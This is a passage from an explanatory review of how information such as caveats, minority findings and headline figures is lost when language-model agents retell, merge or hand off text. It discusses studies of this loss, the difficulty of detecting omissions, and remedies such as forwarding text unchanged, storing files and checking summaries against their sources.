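The main figure should reach the top of the hierarchy. The $4.7 million cost in the library article usually survived 100 retellings, and a report on the price of ending the contracts would make little sense without a total. Agents are more likely to misstate what the total covers. Like the 40% in the library text, it could become attached to the wrong thing, so that a total for 90 contracts is reported as the total for all 125.

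Unlike a retelling chain, a hierarchy also has to calculate its headline figure. If some reports are missing, the agents above can add up the rest and pass on a precise but incomplete total. Sehgal and colleagues found a risk of this kind in an earlier campaign with their fault-finding agent, which divides its work among smaller workers. Of 554 workers, 98 passed on nothing, and the agent that wrote the verdict could not tell them from workers that had found nothing. If the same share of the 125 contract agents passed on nothing and their fees were typical, the total would be about 18% too low, and the wording of the final report would not reveal the error.

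### Results that would refute the predictions

One experiment could test the three predictions about reports. A researcher would plant a warning, an isolated finding and a set of fees in 125 reports, then have agents reduce the same reports to 500 words through one, two or three levels of merging. Because the final length stays the same, any difference between the versions would come from depth rather than the amount of compression. If some of the agents wrote from the original reports, the experiment would also test whether Liu's result for repeated summaries carries over to a hierarchy. To test the prediction about orders, the researcher would plant exclusions in the company's request and check which ones reach the bottom agents.

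| Content | Status of the prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Omissions measured for one brief; build-up over levels inferred | Agents three levels down receive as many exclusions and as much background as agents one level down, without seeing the original task |
| Warnings | Survival and loss of detail measured separately in chains; untested in hierarchies | Warnings that reach the top keep their conditions and urgency as often as they keep their subject |
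| Minority findings | Measured in debates; inferred for merged reports | A finding from one report reaches the top as often as an equally important one from many reports |
| Headline figures | Survival measured in one news article; errors in coverage untested | The total disappears as often as minor figures do, or it survives and its stated coverage is nearly always correct |

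## Can the loss be noticed or prevented?

A reader at the end of a chain, or a model that checks only the final version, has no original to compare the text with. People rate some relayed texts as thinner or less balanced than the originals, and others as more credible. Passing text on unchanged prevents loss, and writing each summary from the original material keeps loss from building up. Most other remedies only make the loss easier to find.

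### What readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people online for each of their five kinds of content. Each person read only one version, either the original text or text that had gone through 100 retellings and a final rewrite for a human reader.

Readers answered four factual questions about the library article. Those given the original got 81% right, and those given the relayed version got 42%. In the relayed group, 88% knew the level of public support and 78% knew the cost, but only 2% knew the number of jobs and 1% knew who had voted against the project. The relayed text evidently kept the first two facts and lost the others, so the size of the drop depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose. The drop would have been much smaller if all four questions had been about headline figures.

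The paper's text gives the original article a score of 3.24 correct answers out of 4 (the 81%), but its table gives 3.49 with a standard deviation of 1.34. The table is probably wrong. On a scale from 0 to 4, an average of 3.49 can have a standard deviation that large only if practically everyone scored either 0 or 4. The text also gives 3.49 as the original article's rating for having enough information, so it seems the number was entered in the wrong row.

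The readers also rated the texts on scales from 1 to 7.

| Text | What readers rated | Original | Relayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library article | Enough information | 3.49 | 2.86 |
| Cautious sweetener text | Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Cautious sweetener text | Appropriately confident | 3.72 | 4.74 |
| Assertive sweetener text | Credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Assertive sweetener text | Appropriately confident | 3.65 | 4.41 |
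| Access to personal data | Presents multiple perspectives fairly | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Campus speaker | Presents both sides fairly | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Mild emotional post | Genuine | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| Intense emotional post | Genuine | 6.02 | 4.74 |

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude from the first row that readers sensed something was missing from the news article. But even the original scored below the midpoint of 4, and a lower rating does not show that readers knew what was missing. The rating fell much more for the campus speaker text. One printed version of that text still names two considerations on each side, so readers may have found it unfair because it no longer gave the reasons.

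The sweetener texts are the exception, because readers preferred the relayed versions. The researchers had written the originals to sound unusually timid or boastful, and Gemini turned both into more ordinary prose. This shows that readers prefer moderate wording to either extreme, but not that retelling makes a well-judged science article more credible. Testing that would require a comparison with one of the moderate texts from the same series.

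Length may also explain the difference. The library article became much shorter, and Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that readers could take this as a sign that something is missing. The sweetener texts had only 55 to 60 words to begin with. Readers would not have this sign if a chain replaced content without shortening the text, as some translation chains do.

Readers were also more willing to share some texts after language models had retold them. For the cautious sweetener text, willingness to share rose from 3.19 to 4.20, although readers were no more willing to use sweeteners.

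Opinions changed less than these ratings. Support for the library project and for hosting the speaker did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who read the relayed campus text were less confident in their own position than those who read the original (4.61 versus 5.31), and they gave more weight to safety.

### A version for human readers

In the library chains, the final step, in which the model wrote for a human reader, restored little or no detail. The average number of tracked elements rose only from 8.7 to 8.8, or about ten elements across all 100 chains. Even this gain may be due to rounding, because elsewhere the paper gives the average before the step as 8.8.

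The model had no way to recover the missing facts. It could have warned the reader that the article seemed incomplete, but the instruction did not require that. The same step greatly changed the tone of the anxious and angry posts, so rewriting a text for a new audience can change its tone without restoring lost facts.

### Can a model tell that something is missing?

Models have trouble finding omissions even when they have the original. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. They did poorly, especially when fewer parts were missing. Models that reason before answering often wrote reasoning three times as long as the document.

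Performance improved substantially when the researchers put a placeholder at each gap. They suggest that gaps are hard to detect because attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the parts of its input to one another, has nothing to act on there. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that review AI-written clinical notes. When a note omits something, the reviewer has no text to quote as it would for a wrong dose. A panel that checked the reviewers' findings upheld 32.2% of the reported wrong doses, 24.6% of the fabrications and only 6.1% of the omissions. The panel may have dismissed real omissions, or many of the reported ones may not have been errors.

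A checker that lacks the original can do little more than test whether a text contradicts itself. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied this in a four-stage pipeline where each agent saw only the previous agent's text. With no check, 60.7% of the false or unsupported claims survived to the end, compared with 58.4% when there was a check at the last stage. In one example, the final agent approved a passage about Boeing's rising costs as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning", although it had no documents to check the figures against.

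The share of errors that escaped detection also rose, from 24.6% at the first handoff to 89.3% at the last. Missing facts should be even harder to detect, because a checker could at least see the claims that contained these errors.

None of these studies gave a model the last text of a retelling chain and asked what was missing. A capable model might recognise the kind of detail that had been lost, because a report of a 6–3 vote usually says who opposed the measure and why. It could not supply Robert Tran's name, but pointing out the gap might lead someone to open the source. Researchers could test this by mixing the final library texts with short articles that were complete from the start and asking models to tell them apart.

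### Which remedies prevent loss?

| Remedy | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write each summary from the record | Stops losses from building up, but each summary still loses something | The writer has to reread the record |
| Forward text unchanged | Prevents loss in whatever the agent forwards | The next agent has more to read |
| Pass on files or links | Makes lost details recoverable, if the next agent opens the file | Storage and extra reading |
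| Use fixed fields for figures and caveats | Makes some gaps visible | Someone has to predict what will matter |
| Check the report against its source | Reveals loss, which someone then has to correct | Someone has to read the source again |

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested no remedies and left them to later studies. Liu compared several ways of handing over the same work, as did KC and Budathoki, but neither paper included a check against the source.

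### Writing from the record

In the earlier example where every retelling keeps 90% of the details, the sixth version has only 53% of them, but a sixth summary written directly from the original would have 90%. Working from the original still doesn't prevent the loss in a single retelling, which removed about half the hedges in the library article.

The best evidence comes from Liu's hidden-rule worlds, where notes written from the record recovered most of the handoff loss for the two strongest models. Liu recommends storing the record outside the agents' working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary, and says this uses storage rather than context. That is true for the agent that does the next job, which still receives only a short note, but the summary writer has to read everything that came before.

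In a sequence of eight lives, writers who use only the latest life read eight lives in total. Writers who use the whole record read

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 8 = 36$$

lives, or 4.5 times as many. With $n$ lives, the ratio is $(n+1)/2$, so it keeps growing as the job gets longer. Liu reports that the sequences that used the record cost several times more to run, and therefore tested them on fewer worlds.

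A compromise would be to have writers return to the record only occasionally. If only the fourth and eighth writers read all of it, the total reading would fall from 36 lives to 18. Liu did not test how much of the benefit would remain. If the record is too long for one prompt, the writer would also need a way to search it, and could miss something important.

### Forwarding text unchanged

An agent can't distort a message that it forwards without rewriting. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, tested this idea on its own product. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* (Fu-Hinthorn, 2025) describes the test, which used GPT-4o on 100 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. In one arrangement, a supervisor agent gave each request to a subagent and rewrote the subagent's answer for the customer. In another, the agent that did the work replied to the customer directly.

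Direct replies scored slightly better and used fewer tokens. Fu-Hinthorn attributes both differences to the supervisor's rewriting and compares it to the game of telephone. LangChain then gave the supervisor a tool that sends a subagent's answer to the customer unchanged, which Fu-Hinthorn says reduced paraphrasing errors.

The supervisor's overall score rose by nearly 50%, but forwarding was only one of several changes. LangChain also hid the supervisor's routing messages from the subagents and tried different names for the tool that assigns work. Fu-Hinthorn does not report how much of the gain came from forwarding alone.

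Each task needed only one subagent, so the supervisor never had to combine answers. Forwarding is easiest in that situation. In the example of the 125 supplier contracts, forwarding every 500-word report would give the top agent 62,500 words to read. The agent would have every exit fee but would be more likely to make mistakes, because models become less reliable as their input grows.

Forwarding more text does not always increase total token use. In KC and Budathoki's coding tasks, successors that received the first agent's full log had far more to read at the start than those that received notes, but they avoided repeating work. The table gives the median number of input tokens, in millions, that a successor used over the whole task.

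| Successor | Files only | Full log | Free-form notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.63 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Gemma | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Devstral | 3.94 | 1.66 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Gemma and Devstral used the fewest tokens when they had the log, whereas Qwen used fewer with notes than with the log. All three successors used the most tokens when they had only the files.

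Information about earlier work helped most when the first agent had failed a test and started responding to the failure, raising the success rate by up to 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral. The files show what the first agent changed, but not which test failed or what the agent was trying to fix.

KC and Budathoki then repeated the experiment with each of the three models as the first agent, which produced 510 handoffs and 6,120 runs. The full log reduced the successor's work in all nine pairings. No format was best for every successor, so developers would have to test the models in their own system.

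### Files and links

An agent can also save its work in a file and send the next agent only a reference to it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recommends this for some kinds of output, to limit the "game of telephone". In the system it describes, a lead agent plans the research, several Claude subagents search in parallel, and the lead agent combines what they find. Anthropic says that having subagents pass references works especially well for code, reports and charts.

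Storing a report in a file prevents loss if the report reaches the user without passing through the lead agent. When the lead agent writes the final answer itself, the file helps only if the agent opens it. Models do not always make good use of such files, as Salle and colleagues found when they let agents consult their full history.

Anthropic does not report how much information this method preserves. Its multi-agent system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal research test, but that comparison covers the whole design. Anthropic also says that multi-agent systems typically use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, but does not say how storing files affects this.

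Stored records can help developers even if no agent reads them. Anthropic's users complained that agents were "not finding obvious information", and the engineers could not see why. Once they recorded every step, they could tell whether an agent had searched badly, chosen a poor source or run into a broken tool. Such records reveal a loss after the user has received the report, so they can only help with later ones.

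### Fixed fields

A form with a space for each figure and caveat works like the placeholders in *AbsenceBench*, because an empty space shows that something is missing. A form for the library article might have spaces for the cost, the vote, the objections and who made them. Each figure would also need a label, because a later model given only "40%" could still misreport an overrun on a past parks project as a forecast.

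The evidence that fixed fields help is weak. KC and Budathoki's structured notes had fields for changed files, test evidence, uncertainty and the risk of having to undo a change. Successor agents given these notes solved about as many tasks as those given free-form notes. A fixed structure did not help in Liu's worlds either. But these comparisons measured only how well the next agent did, not whether each figure and caveat reached it, so the fields may have preserved details that the task did not require.

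*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) tests message formats more directly in relays with several handoffs. It measures what survives by asking a separate model 12 questions about each message and by searching for exact strings from the source. Its main conclusion is that a format's effect depends on how capable the relaying model is. A format that works with a large model may therefore not work with a small one, and the paper notes that developers are giving relay jobs to small models to save money.

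Software can avoid this problem by filling in some fields itself. In KC and Budathoki's notes, it copied details such as the latest test command from the log. Because no model rewrites these fields, copying them protects the details as well as forwarding does and takes much less text. But software can copy only what it can find, and a warning in the middle of a long paragraph is harder to find than a test command.

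Fixed fields can also improve the instructions passed down a hierarchy of agents. Anthropic first let its lead agent send short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now recommends that each instruction state the objective, the format of the answer, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the task. It reports no figures for the improvement.

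A form only has fields for what its designer expected. If no field covers late-payment penalties, a completed form may still omit one, and readers could be less likely to look further because the form looks tidy.

### Checking against the source

After the subagents finish their research, Anthropic's system runs a separate citation agent, which searches the source documents for the passage that supports each claim in the report. A check like this could expose the invented start date of January 2024 in the library text, but not the omission of the 35 jobs, because it only checks claims that are in the report.

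To find omissions, the checker has to start from the source and look for each important item in the report. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* offers some support for this approach. In that study, the best prompt found by an automated search had the reviewing model go through a list of items and check whether each was present.

Someone still has to write the list. One list of fees, deadlines and exceptions could serve for all documents of one kind, such as supplier contracts. A news article or research report would need its own list, and a model that wrote it might overlook the same details that the summarising model left out.

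The results of *The Hallucination Snowball* suggest checking after every handoff, since errors are easiest to catch early. A checker that has the source might also catch them at the end of the chain, but by then other agents may have acted on them.

Checking a random sample of the reports takes less work than checking all 125, which would mean reading every contract twice. If one report in ten has lost something important, a sample of 20 will include at least one of those reports about nine times in ten. The company would then know that it had a problem, but not which of the other 105 reports to correct.

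Checks can also miss a loss because they measure the wrong thing. Anthropic has a model grade its research reports for completeness, which it defines as covering everything the user asked for. A report on a contract could leave out a penalty and still get full marks if nobody had thought to ask about it.
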